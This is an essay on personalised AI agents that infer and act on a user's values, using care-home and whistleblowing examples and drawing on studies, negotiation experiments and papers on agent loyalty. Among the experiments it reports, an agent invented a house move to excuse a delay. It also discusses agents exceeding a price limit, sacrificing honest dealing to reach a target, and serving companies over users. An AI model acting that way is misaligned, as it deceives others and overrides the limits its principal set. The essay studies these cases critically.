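The main advantage of a rule set is that the user can read it. If the agent books a restaurant she can't eat at, she can find out whether the rule was missing or the system misapplied it. Rule sets also separate what someone dislikes from what she will not do. Watson and colleagues give the example of one person who dislikes aubergine but would eat it at a group meal, and another whose religion forbids pork.

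Rules work better for pork than for the promise to the father. The daughter could select a rule set about family duty and turn it up to 4, but its author never met her family, and a setting of 4 doesn't determine whether her brother's convenience counts as family duty. If she also selects a rule set about looking after her own health, the two will soon conflict. The system can then sensibly stop and ask her, but the rules can't help her decide at the point where she most needs help.

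Watson and colleagues report that the superego cut harmful output by up to 98.3% on standard safety tests. With Claude Sonnet 4, the system refused every request in one test's harmful set. These are good safety results, but they don't measure whether the agent's behaviour matched what a particular user cared about. A system could refuse every harmful request and still misunderstand its users' values.

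### A month of conversation with Day

Yun and colleagues compared an AI's picture of people's values with the people's own. They designed their method, the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, mainly to study how people react to such a picture. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. Each participant chatted with Day, a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 and told to act like a curious friend. Day's instructions didn't mention values. On average, participants sent it 159 messages over 24 days.

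They then had a long, three-stage interview. In the first stage, each participant explored a map of topics that an AI had extracted from the chats and sorted into areas such as work, people and leisure. Participants mostly agreed that the map represented their values accurately, with an average rating of 3.95 out of 5. Several were startled by how much they had revealed.

In the second stage, four versions of an AI answered five questions as if they were the participant. One question was about wealth, and one was about whether community or individual freedom matters more. The other three were ones the participant would use to vet a new friend, such as "what does love mean to you". Participants rated each answer from 1 to 6 for how much it was like them, without knowing which version had written it.

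| What the AI used | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats with Day | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Yun and colleagues convert these ratings into percentages. The version with the chats scored 77% overall, which is a converted rating, not the share of answers it got right. The version with random values scored 51% on the same measure, largely because bland, pleasant answers sound a bit like everyone. More surprisingly, 19 questionnaire scores worked almost as well as a month of conversation.

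The ratings also don't separate what the AI said from how it said it. A participant might give a high rating to an answer that sounded like her but took a position she only half shared. The researchers knew this and asked people to explain their ratings. Some said an answer expressed what they believed but that they would never put it that way.

In the third stage, the AI used the chats to fill in the values questionnaire on each participant's behalf. Across the 19 values, it matched the participant's own rating exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. For comparison, two people who filled in a six-point scale at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. A better baseline would be an AI that gave everyone the typical answer, since people's answers about values tend to be similar.

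The AI's ranking of values had a correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' own, which Yun and colleagues call moderate. A perfect match would be 1, and 0 would mean no relationship. The AI did best on humility and achievement. It tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. An agent with this bias could underestimate how much tradition matters to the daughter when advising her about a promise to her father.

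The AI's answers to the three items for each value were also slightly more consistent with each other than the participants' answers were. This is little evidence of accuracy, because an AI that classified a participant as ambitious, rightly or wrongly, would give high ratings to all three items about achievement.

### Why five people preferred the AI's portrait

Participants then saw two charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the AI's. Without knowing which was which, they chose the chart that described them better. Fifteen chose the one based on their own answers, and five chose the AI's.

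Guessing could explain why a quarter of these people chose the AI's chart, so the result doesn't show that the AI knew them better than they knew themselves. If all 20 had guessed, about ten would have chosen the AI's chart. If only half had seen little difference and guessed, that alone would account for about five people choosing it.

The participant was also the only judge of the charts, with nothing independent to check them against. She could have chosen one because it flattered her or because it emphasised what she had been talking about for the past hour. By then she had also explored the AI's map of her conversations and read its imitations of her, which may have changed how she saw herself and so made the AI's chart look more like her.

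The strongest sign of this came after the choice, when participants read the AI's reasons for each rating. The man who had rated national security 5 read the AI's explanation that he didn't really think about the issue and said, "Wait, this one is really true." In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report that some participants found the reasons so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves. The paper calls this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement.

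If this man took the questionnaire again, he might well give national security a lower rating. The AI's accuracy score would then rise, even though it had learned nothing new about him.

Some of the changes look like real self-knowledge. The participant who had misread the questions was right to prefer an answer based on a correct reading. Another rated her care for nature 5, saw that the AI had rated it 2, and admitted that she cares a lot but does little about it. To distinguish insight from the AI's influence, researchers could ask participants the same questions some weeks later, without showing them the AI's answers again, or ask participants' friends who had never seen the chart.

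### What a fair score would look like

An AI can't reasonably be expected to predict a person's answers more consistently than the person repeats them. People give different answers to the same question two weeks apart because they are tired, read it differently or never had a firm view. Researchers therefore need to know how often a person gives the same answer twice before they can judge how good a prediction is.

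In an invented example, the daughter answers 100 questions about her values, and an AI predicts 70 of her answers correctly. Two weeks later she retakes the test and gives the same answer to 80 of the questions. Dividing 70% by 80% gives 0.875, so the AI matched her original answers seven eighths as well as she did herself. Its 70% looks mediocre against a perfect score but rather good against her own consistency, which is a more realistic standard.

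The corrected score can mislead as well. An AI that predicted 35% of someone's answers would also score 0.875 if the person repeated only 40% of them, but that score wouldn't justify letting the AI act on that person's behalf. If an AI with no information about the daughter could predict 65% of her answers by always giving the most common answer, its corrected score would be about 0.81. What the first AI had learned about her would then have added only about 0.06.

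Some of the daughter's 20 changed answers may also be real changes of mind. If she changed her answer about the promise because she spent the fortnight thinking hard about it, an AI that predicted her old answer is out of date. The correction treats real changes and noise alike.

Yun and colleagues compared their AI's answers with answers from only one sitting of the questionnaire, so their figures don't show how close the AI came to this limit. The participant who had chosen answers near the middle of the scale said that if she took the questionnaire again, she might give more opinionated answers, as the AI had. In a group of 20, a few people like her could change the results quite a bit.

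An average score also doesn't show which answers the AI got wrong. An agent could predict the daughter's views on recycling, holidays and punctuality perfectly, get her view of the promise wrong, and still have an excellent average.

### Whether values fit together well enough to infer

An agent can't ask its user about everything, so it has to infer some of the user's values. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI systems can fill gaps in their training data because "all the true things are connected in the world". Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that this works much less well for values than for facts.

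Queloz illustrates the good case with a noughts-and-crosses grid that contains a single x. Suppose we know that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. We can then infer that it isn't in the right-hand column. Similarly, if New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York.

His argument that values are different draws on value pluralism, a tradition he associates with Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams:

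1. There are many distinct values. Pluralists reject the view, which utilitarians hold, that everything worthwhile is worthwhile because it contributes to one master value such as satisfying people's preferences.
2. Some of these values conflict. Sometimes this is only because time is short, but truthfulness and kindness, or loyalty and honesty, can pull apart however much time a person has. This happens within one person's values as well as between people.
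3. Conflicting values often share no common scale. No exchange rate fixes how much kindness makes up for a lie, and no general rule always ranks one above the other. People can still compare them and have good reasons for their choice, but the reasons depend on the situation.
4. So truths about what is valuable needn't fit together into one consistent system in the way that truths about geography do.

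If this is right, an AI can't recover missing truths about values from the known ones the way it could recover a missing fact about the grid. But Queloz says that the AI's ability to go beyond its data "will be hampered", not that it will be absent.

He is also writing about moral and political truths in general. To apply the argument to a personal agent, we have to assume that one person's values are untidy in the same way. This is plausible, and the pluralists' examples suggest it. The daughter's agent may have a record that she values fairness, keeping her word and her father's safety, but it can't work out from this list what she would do when keeping her word is unfair to her and unsafe for him.

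The argument is a good reason for an agent not to remove conflicts between a person's values. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false and should go. But when the daughter's promise conflicts with her father's safety and she chooses the care home, the promise isn't worthless. She may regret breaking it and try to make it up to him, and Queloz thinks the losing value survives through this kind of regret. An agent that deleted the promise to make her profile consistent would understand her less well.

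It is a weaker argument against guessing at all. If people who share some values are fairly likely to share others, an AI can make predictions even if those values don't form a logical system. In Yun and colleagues' study, people recognised answers about wealth that the AI wrote using 19 questionnaire scores as their own far more than answers written from random values. In another case, the AI correctly inferred how much a participant cared about national security from his interest in strategy games, the risks of AI and law school.

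But the same method failed on a man who talked about meditation. He gave caring for nature the highest possible rating and thought its connection to meditation was obvious, while the AI gave it a 2. The AI's explanations didn't reliably show which inferences were good, because its reasons for the wrong ones could be persuasive too. An agent may reasonably guess that its user would prefer a care home with a garden, but it should ask her before guessing that she would break a promise.

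### The judgement that remains

Queloz's second argument would apply even if an AI had a perfect model of its user, one that included every consideration that carries weight with her. She would still have to judge which of them matters most in her situation, and he thinks nobody can do this for her.

Kaleido is an AI model that lists the values bearing on a situation and scores each for relevance. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, it might list honesty and the friend's wellbeing. The list can remind people of something they had overlooked. But Kaleido's developers trained it on text from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, so the score mostly reflects how likely GPT-4 was to mention that value and doesn't measure how important the value is to the person deciding.

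Queloz accepts that training on the user's own values could narrow this gap. He argues that "What should I do?" can be two different questions. A person may want to know which option the relevant considerations favour, which a good advisor could tell her. Or she may already know this and be wondering whether to go ahead. Someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting may know all the reasons for each and still have to find out which matter more to her.

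Queloz argues that even if the daughter decided to do whatever the AI recommends, she would still have to settle when and how to do it. This is a fair point about an AI that only advises, but an agent that acts can settle those details too. If her agent may sign contracts, it could choose the home, the room and the moving date while she is at work. Queloz gives a reason she might not want this, since the choice would no longer express what mattered to her, but he hasn't shown that a person can't hand over such a decision.

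Leuenberger (2025) argued in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* that the personal character of these decisions is a reason to prefer generic advisors to personalised ones.

If an agent tells the daughter that, given her values, she should choose the care home, it sounds as though she has already decided, and to disagree she has to dispute a description of herself. If a generic advisor tells her that safety usually outweighs an old promise, she can easily see that she still has to decide whether it does for her.

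Queloz agreed that the untidiness of values counts against personalised advisors, but replied in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) that it also limits generic ones. This seems right, because a generic advisor also has no common scale for safety and promises. Whenever it recommends one over the other, it applies somebody's judgement of their importance. The user may find that judgement easier to question because nobody has told her that it is her own.

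Lang thinks personalised advisors have advantages over generic ones if they can handle the Anchoring Problem, which he believes they can within limits. In co-reasoning, the agent pushes a user to face gaps between what she says she values, what she hopes to value and what she does. A generic advisor couldn't do this because it would have no record of any of these. Lang also sees co-reasoning as the user's safeguard against an agent that hijacks her values.

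Co-reasoning partly answers Queloz's worry, because the user supplies the judgements of importance that the agent can't infer. Queloz makes a separate, political objection to the design in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025). On balance, Lang has the better case for users who want help living up to a value, such as the lapsed vegetarian, because a generic advisor could tell her about animal welfare but not remind her that she used to care about it.

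His safeguard assumes that users can defend their views when they reason with an AI. But the man who gave up his view on national security did so in something quite like co-reasoning. He could see his own answer and the AI's answer with its reasons, and he accepted what the AI had inferred from his silence.

An agent could make this less likely by asking for the user's view and her reasons before showing its own. It could also record what she has said separately from what it has inferred, and mark subjects that have never come up. The daughter's profile would then list money as "never discussed", which would prompt the agent to ask her about it before writing to any care homes.

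## Acting for a person: representation and loyalty

Once the daughter has told her agent what she can afford, it can start writing to care homes. Mistakes about her values now do more harm, because other people will act on what the agent tells them. A manager might hold a room for her father and turn another family away.

An agent represents a person when it acts in her name, with her permission and for her purposes. That leaves open how much the agent should decide for itself. A delegate carries out her instructions, while a trustee uses its own judgement on her behalf. The politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament should be a trustee in this sense.

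### One negotiation, two agents

Suppose the daughter tells her agent to get a trial month at the home near the park for at most £1,400 a week. The manager offers a room that opens onto the garden for £1,450 a week. Another family will take it at six o'clock if the daughter doesn't, but she is at work and not answering messages.

An agent acting as a delegate turns the room down because it costs more than the limit she set. An agent acting as a trustee might accept it. Its records show that she badly wants a garden for her father, and the extra cost is about £200 over the month, so it predicts that she would say yes.

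Now suppose the manager agrees to £1,350 but mentions that the home is about to cut its night staff from two people to one. The daughter set no condition about night staff. The delegate signs, since it has the right home at the right price, but the trustee holds off because both of the father's falls happened at night.

Having the agent act as a delegate protects the daughter if its judgement is poor, but doesn't make up for gaps in her instructions. An agent acting as a trustee can fill those gaps, but only as well as it has modelled her values. It seems sensible to let an agent act as a trustee on decisions she can easily reverse and as a delegate on the rest. With the garden room, it could offer the manager a small deposit to hold the room until morning.

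The law that governs human agents already combines the two roles. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies that law to AI. An agent must follow lawful instructions and stay within the authority the principal has granted. It must also interpret those instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes it has to ask the principal.

### The principal-agent problem

Handing a task to someone else is risky because they may have different aims and are hard to supervise. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The daughter could check every email before her agent sends it, but then delegating would save her little work.

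Part of the problem is that the agent has information its principal doesn't. Before the daughter hands over the job, she can't easily tell whether a general-purpose assistant is good at care contracts. Afterwards she can see the contract it got, but not the others it could have got. Human agents have a legal duty to tell their principals about facts that matter to the job. Kolt points out that this duty is hard to apply to an AI agent, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

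The agent also needs discretion, since no instruction covers everything. In an example that Kolt borrows, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say what it may sell, to whom, or how. A capable agent may well reach the target by sacrificing things that are harder to measure, such as honest dealing.

One remedy is to train agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often. But an agent that asks about everything saves its user very little work.

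Discretion gets harder to control when an agent passes work to other agents. The common law generally allows such delegation only if the principal seems to have consented, or in an emergency when the agent can't reach her. The daughter's agent might engage a second agent to compare inspection reports. Kolt asks whether the second agent should report to her or only to the first. If it reports only to the first, she may never find out who has seen her father's medical history.

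The last part of the problem is loyalty, because human agents are tempted to serve themselves. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and an agent with no interests of its own can still serve the company's interests rather than the user's.

### Who else has a claim on the agent

The daughter's agent might search for homes on a listing site that earns a fee whenever a home fills a room. If the site offers her its own free agent, that agent could follow all her instructions and still choose only among the homes that pay. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect companies to look for ways to make money from agents. They think much depends on whether an agent works inside one platform or across several.

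An agent's knowledge of its user is also worth money to advertisers. Helen Toner's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* compares personalised chatbots with Facebook, which used its data to infer how users were feeling at particular moments. An agent that has talked to the daughter at three in the morning after a bad night would already have that information.

The duty of loyalty in common law would rule out a lot of this. As Kolt sets it out, an agent may not:

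- profit from a deal that it makes for its principal, for instance by taking a commission from the care home;
- support the other side in the deal, for instance by telling the manager how desperate the daughter is;
- compete with its principal or help her competitors, such as the other family that wants the garden room;
- use her property or confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's, for instance by using the father's medical history to sell him a stairlift.

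The ban on helping competitors is awkward for AI companies, because the same model could be working for the daughter, the other family and the care home at once. Separate copies that share no memory might be enough to keep her secrets, but she would have to trust the company's claim that they were separate.

Kolt discusses several ways to turn loyalty into rules for AI agents. An agent could have to disclose conflicts of interest and keep its user's information confidential. The law could also presume that an agent was disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user. In practice, the daughter's agent would need to record which homes it left out and why.

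Somebody would have to read that record, though, and Kolt doubts that monitoring can keep up with agents that act very fast and for reasons people can't interpret. Compliance with a ban on commissions seems easier to check, because an auditor can look for payments without understanding the agent's reasoning.

### Krier's personal advocate

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks loyal agents could settle many disputes that people now leave to governments. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal that left both better off. Finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually costs too much, so governments make general rules.

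Krier proposes giving everyone a personal advocate, an agent that knows its user's values and circumstances and bargains with other people's agents. If your child has asthma, for example, your agent might set a price for diesel lorries to enter your street. A delivery lorry's agent compares this price with the cost of a detour, and either pays you or reroutes the lorry. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the road.

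The same method could determine whether a developer may put up an ugly building. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The building goes ahead if the developer agrees to pay.

Somebody first has to decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet, because whoever starts with the right gets paid for giving it up. Krier leaves this to existing law and democratic politics. He also accepts that a poor farmer might sell his right to clean air cheaply because he needs the cash. He suggests public funding for people who can't afford a good agent, much as governments pay for public defenders. Shahidi and colleagues agree that agents would make bargaining cheaper, but they also expect new problems, including congestion and prices that are deliberately hard to compare.

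In Krier's account, the law and the provider's terms of service limit the advocate's loyalty to its user. If the terms allow the provider to take commissions, the agent serves its user only where that doesn't conflict with earning them. He expects competition to deal with this, since users will leave agents that serve them badly, but that only works if users can tell when this is happening.

### The slaughterhouse next door

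Krier's examples mostly concern nuisances that money can make up for, such as noise, traffic and pollution. Moral objections are harder to settle this way. For example, a user might object on moral grounds to her neighbour's plan to open a small slaughterhouse, and his agent might offer hers £20,000 if she drops the objection.

If she is worried about the smell and the lorries, this may be a fair deal. But if she thinks that killing animals for food is wrong, the money does not address her objection, because the animals would still bear the harm. A delegate told to "get the best deal you can" might accept anyway, as might a trustee whose records show that she worries about her mortgage.

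Her agent could name an impossibly high price instead. But Krier wants to stop homeowners from extorting developers, so he suggests that people who keep demanding huge sums should pay a regular fee based on their asking price or lose some of their voting weight. Those who block a project would also have to compensate everyone who would have gained from it. If she names an impossible price because she won't sell, she looks the same as someone who is bluffing, so she would end up paying for refusing on principle.

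Krier does say that some things should have no price, but he means catastrophes that he wants the state to prevent, such as an engineered pandemic. A slaughterhouse is nothing like that, and is legal in most places.

Krier also describes a second kind of negotiation, in which everyone has an equal vote regardless of wealth, and recommends it for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. This would suit the objector much better. She might lose the vote, but she would still be well represented, because her agent would have opposed the slaughterhouse on her behalf throughout. Krier leaves it unclear who decides which disputes go to a vote, and he uses prices to settle his own example of the ugly building, even though it concerns neighbourhood character.

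Some compromises would represent her well. The neighbour might agree to kill half as many animals and let an inspector film the work. She could accept this for the same reason she objected. She might also take the £20,000 and give it to a campaign that would save more animals than the slaughterhouse kills. A user who cares mainly about the number of deaths could think this an excellent trade, while one who refuses to profit from killing would be horrified. Both may have sent the council the same letter, so the agent has to ask her which view she holds.

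A reasonable test is whether she could defend the deal using her reasons for objecting. By this test, the agent can accept money for the smell, but it can accept money for the animals only if she decides to take it herself. She may well do so if she needs the money and doubts that her objection will stop anything, and the agent can then carry out her decision. It would betray her if it made that trade on its own because she usually prefers more money, or if it later recorded that she no longer minds about the animals.

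Her agent could betray her even by making an exploratory offer. If it asks the neighbour's agent for £40,000 just to see what happens, it has told the neighbour that she would drop her objection for money.

### When agents bargained for people

Experiments have so far tested agents on much easier tasks. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. The researchers gave each player a private value for each colour, so they knew exactly what every player was trying to achieve.

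Each person played three games and could use the same AI model in a different role each time. The Advisor recommended moves, the Coach commented on the player's own ideas, and the Delegate bargained without asking for approval, which makes it more like a trustee in the sense used here. Players preferred the Advisor (44%) to the Delegate (19%), much as the participants in Park and colleagues' study were more willing to take an AI's advice than to let it act. But only access to the Delegate significantly raised the groups' total earnings. In the other two games, players often changed or ignored the AI's offers, which were better on average than their own. The Delegate also produced a 21.6% increase in gains for players who bargained without AI help.

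Keeping control was therefore expensive. But the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a good result in this game. The daughter might turn down the lowest price her agent negotiates because she doesn't want to put more pressure on a home that is struggling to pay its nurses. An experiment that measured only money would count her choice as a mistake.

A good price also doesn't show that an agent bargained as its user would have. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared human players with language models and found that their overall results could look alike even when they bargained differently. The people made concessions because they cared about fairness, whereas the models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

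In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's own belongings. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and posted listings and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

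Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. This is encouraging, though satisfaction is a loose measure of whether the agents did what people wanted. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which suited his taste but which he probably wouldn't have bought himself. Another agent, negotiating with its user's colleague over a day out with a dog, apologised in the user's name for a delay and blamed a recent house move that it had invented. Anthropic suspects that the model made up such details because it was playing the part of a human.

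Instructions about bargaining style made little measurable difference. Agents told to bargain aggressively were no more likely to sell an item and didn't buy at lower prices. They did get higher prices when selling, but Anthropic attributes nearly all of this to the higher asking prices their users had set. A modest effect could go undetected in a group of 69. One participant asked for a friendly agent because he would be dealing with colleagues, and he presumably wanted it to be friendly regardless of the effect on price.

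Other evidence suggests that an agent's behavior can reflect more of the person it represents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially between principals after they delegated the bargaining to agents. This variation could reflect what people value, or just how well they write instructions.

To test whether weaker agents do worse, Anthropic ran three more copies of its market without carrying out the deals. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, or Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced. Opus users completed about two more deals on average than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus represented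 the seller and $38 for the same bicycle when Haiku did.

Users hardly seemed to notice, rating Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If all 28 had chosen by tossing a coin, Opus would have done at least this well about one time in six, so the group is too small to show whether people could tell the difference.

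The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and they traded things like ping-pong balls. Still, they could compare the results of all four markets, which most users won't be able to do. Someone with only one agent never sees the deal that a better one would have made. This makes it less likely that users will abandon agents that serve them poorly, as Krier hopes they will.

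### Queloz's political critique

Nobody had designed the Haiku agents to work against their users, but Queloz's *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, his political objection to Lang's design, considers the possibility that someone might design agents that do. It draws on the liberalism of fear, an outlook associated with the political theorist Judith Shklar, which puts preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good. The evil Queloz has in mind is that powerful companies or states could use personal agents to manipulate the people who rely on them.

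He also fears that personalisation will lead people to respond to injustice by trying to improve themselves. Suppose the daughter is exhausted because she can't find affordable night care in her town. Based on her wish to be more patient, her agent suggests a better sleep routine and a course on setting boundaries with her brother. Both might help, but neither would address the shortage of night care, which she might come to see as a fault in herself.

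Queloz therefore proposes three constraints on personalised AI. Preventing domination should take priority. The public should be able to contest the norms that the agents apply. Designers should recognise that some civic burdens can't be personalised, so citizens have to deal with them together.

In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) agrees that preventing domination matters more than helping users achieve their aspirations. He also supports public contestability, though he has reservations about how much democratic control Queloz wants. But he would not build recognition of civic burdens into the agent, because an agent that pushed Shklar's political beliefs on its user would no longer be personalised.

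Lang also thinks his design, if developers follow it, already rules out most outside interference. Once the agent has a user, it takes in information only from her, so companies could influence her only through the basic theories they build into it, which they could disclose to her. He treats checking that companies comply as a separate, difficult problem.

This defence doesn't apply to an agent that acts. To bargain with a care home, the agent has to read the manager's emails, and any of them could contain text designed to mislead it. The company can also change the agent's underlying model at any time. *Digital Domination* (2025) defines domination as arbitrary and unaccountable power over someone, whether or not anyone uses it. On that definition, a company that can alter the daughter's agent at will and is accountable to nobody already dominates her, even if it has always treated her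 well. Queloz's critique holds in this case. The daughter needs outsiders who can inspect the agent and a practical way to take her records and leave, because she can't protect herself by describing her values more carefully.

Queloz and Lang also disagree about arguments between a user and her agent. Queloz imagines a dispute over what she really values, in which the agent tells her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. She may find that hard to resist, even if the agent is wrong. Lang replies that strong evidence should be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives told her the same thing, or she found the same pattern in her own journals, she would be right to take it seriously.

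But thirty friends each have their own memories, and she can reread her journals herself. One system selected and interpreted all 132 occasions, so a single error could affect all of them. Lang's comparison would be fairer if the agent let her read the original entries, along with any that contradicted its interpretation.

Lang argues that how an agent handles politics depends entirely on its user. Someone who aspires to non-attachment might treat oppression as an obstacle in her own mind, while someone with strong political commitments could use her agent to understand politics better. He is right that an agent shouldn't recruit its user to a cause. But the daughter may think of night care as her own problem only because she has never heard that half the families in her town have it too. Her agent could tell her this, and mention that a carers' group is meeting the council on Thursday, without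 telling her what to value. She might still choose an early night over the meeting.

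## Three ways an AI can help a person reason about morality

An agent can tell its user everything relevant and still leave her unsure what she ought to do. Take Ruth, who works in a company's accounts department. She has found out that her friend Tom claimed about £900 over four months for client dinners that never happened. Company rules require her to report him. Tom is short of money after a divorce and has begged her to keep quiet. If the auditors find the claims first, they will probably blame the junior colleague who approved them. Ruth asks her agent what to do.

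Philosophers have proposed three ways for the AI to respond. It could apply Ruth's own principles and recommend a course of action. It could ask her questions without recommending anything. Or it could use its record of her past to discuss with her what she values, with both of them giving reasons.

### An advisor that applies her principles

Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor needs Ruth's principles before it can advise her about Tom. She can choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic or utilitarian one, programmed with help from experts in that outlook. If, like most people, she has no moral theory, she answers questions about what she thinks is right in various situations, and the advisor works out rules from her answers. Suppose the rules are "stand by your friends" and "don't let anyone else suffer for a wrong that you could expose".

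The advisor then looks for facts that bear on those rules, such as what the company did to the last person who padded their expenses. It ranks the options by how well they fit the rules. Giving Tom until Friday to confess and repay the money might come first, followed by reporting him today, then saying nothing.

Giubilini and Savulescu want such help partly because people lack information, as with the recycling bins, and partly because feelings distort people's judgement. People who fear an outcome tend to think it more likely, so Ruth may overestimate the chance that Tom will lose his job. Even when people judge well, they may be too weak-willed to act on their judgement.

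The model for the advisor is Firth's ideal observer, who has to meet six conditions:

| Firth's condition | What it requires | In the artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every non-moral fact | Weakened: it gathers only the facts that the user's principles make relevant |
| Omnipercipient | Can picture and use all those facts at once | Weakened in the same way |
| Disinterested | Favours no particular person or thing as such | Kept, unless the user instructs it otherwise |
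| Dispassionate | Feels no emotions that could affect its judgement | Kept |
| Consistent | Judges the same way in the same circumstances | Kept |
| Normal in other respects | Is otherwise like an average person | Dropped for the software, though its user is a normal person |

Firth's observer has to know everything because Firth was trying to define morality, and listing the facts that matter morally would have assumed part of the answer. A working advisor can't collect every fact, so it uses the user's principles to choose which ones to consider. This means it can't offer a single verdict for everyone, as the observer does. Two advisors with different users could give opposite advice about Tom without either malfunctioning.

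The condition that the observer is disinterested is also hard to meet in Ruth's case. If her advisor follows the instruction "Stand by your friends", it favours Tom because he is Ruth's friend, which Firth's observer could never do. Giubilini and Savulescu allow such instructions, but they accept that following them doesn't fit definitions of morality based on impartiality. As Ruth gives more weight to loyalty, her advisor becomes less like an ideal observer.

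The advisor has no feelings, but it can still tell Ruth which feelings suit the situation, such as anger at a serious injustice. It can't supply the motivation to act, so she may fully agree with its advice about confronting Tom and still put it off.

### Advice she didn't expect

Suppose the advisor instead recommends reporting Tom today, because each day's delay makes things worse for the junior colleague. Ruth is appalled. Giubilini and Savulescu think surprises like this are one of the advisor's strengths, because they can help her towards reflective equilibrium, a term the philosopher John Rawls made famous. A person reaches it by going back and forth between her general principles and her judgements about particular cases, changing one or the other until they fit.

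Ruth might decide that her principle is right and that she was only dreading Tom's reaction. Or she might keep her judgement and amend the principle, so that people get a chance to put things right before anyone exposes them. Giubilini and Savulescu's utilitarian, whose advisor tells him to give away half his income, might settle on giving a third and soften his principle to match.

In these cases, the person stays within one moral outlook and makes it more coherent. Philosophers call this narrow reflective equilibrium. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also compares that outlook with competing ones. For example, Ruth might notice that under her rules, friendship is one interest to weigh against others, and come to think that friends owe each other more than that.

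To do any of this well, she has to see how the advisor reached its answer. Her principle may be too strict, or her judgement may be off, but the advisor may also have a fact wrong. If its answer depends on the audit being next week when it is in June, she would be foolish to change her principles. If she sees only the recommendation, she can't tell which of these to suspect.

Liu and colleagues doubt that most users would reflect on surprising advice. People tend to accept information that suits their worldview and argue against information that doesn't. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI's judgement when it matched their existing moral and political intuitions. Ruth could dismiss the surprising advice, and an advisor that learned from what she accepted and rejected would soon stop giving her any.

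Ruth can also avoid surprises by choosing the right advisor. Liu and colleagues borrow Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who can't decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. If he asks a priest whose leanings he knows, he has more or less chosen his answer. If Ruth picks a version of the advisor that ranks loyalty first, she has made much of the decision before it reads the receipts.

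Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the advisor could tell users what people they admire have chosen, move users towards more objective moral codes, and perhaps even act as a persuader. These aims are hard to reconcile with the promise to work from the user's own principles. An advisor that applied Ruth's principles while trying to replace them would at least have to tell her that it was doing both.

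### An assistant that only asks

In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that questions its user, as Socrates did, and lets her reach her own answer. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, developed the idea and named the assistant SocrAI. He objects that the artificial moral advisor leaves its user too little to do. Once Ruth has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject the advisor's recommendations. She needn't understand how they follow from her values, so she would probably decide no better next time without the advisor.

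Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, summarise the functions of Lara and Deckers's assistant. With Ruth, it might do the following:

- Check her facts. She is sure that Tom will lose his job, so it asks how she knows and shows her the company's disciplinary policy.
- Ask what she means. She says that reporting him would be a betrayal. Does that cover any secret a friend wants kept, or only one she promised to keep?
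- Look for faulty logic. She has argued that nobody minds about expenses because everyone pads them, and also that the company will ruin Tom if it finds out. These claims are hard to hold together.
- Point out biases that may be distorting her judgement. Lara also wants it to warn her when she is too tired or hungry to think well.
- Help her carry out her decision, for instance with examples of what other people did in similar situations.

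Lara also suggests using virtual reality to help people understand others' points of view. Ruth might spend ten minutes as the junior colleague, sitting across a table from two auditors. Lara wants this to produce only cognitive empathy, which means understanding how someone else thinks and feels without necessarily wanting to help them.

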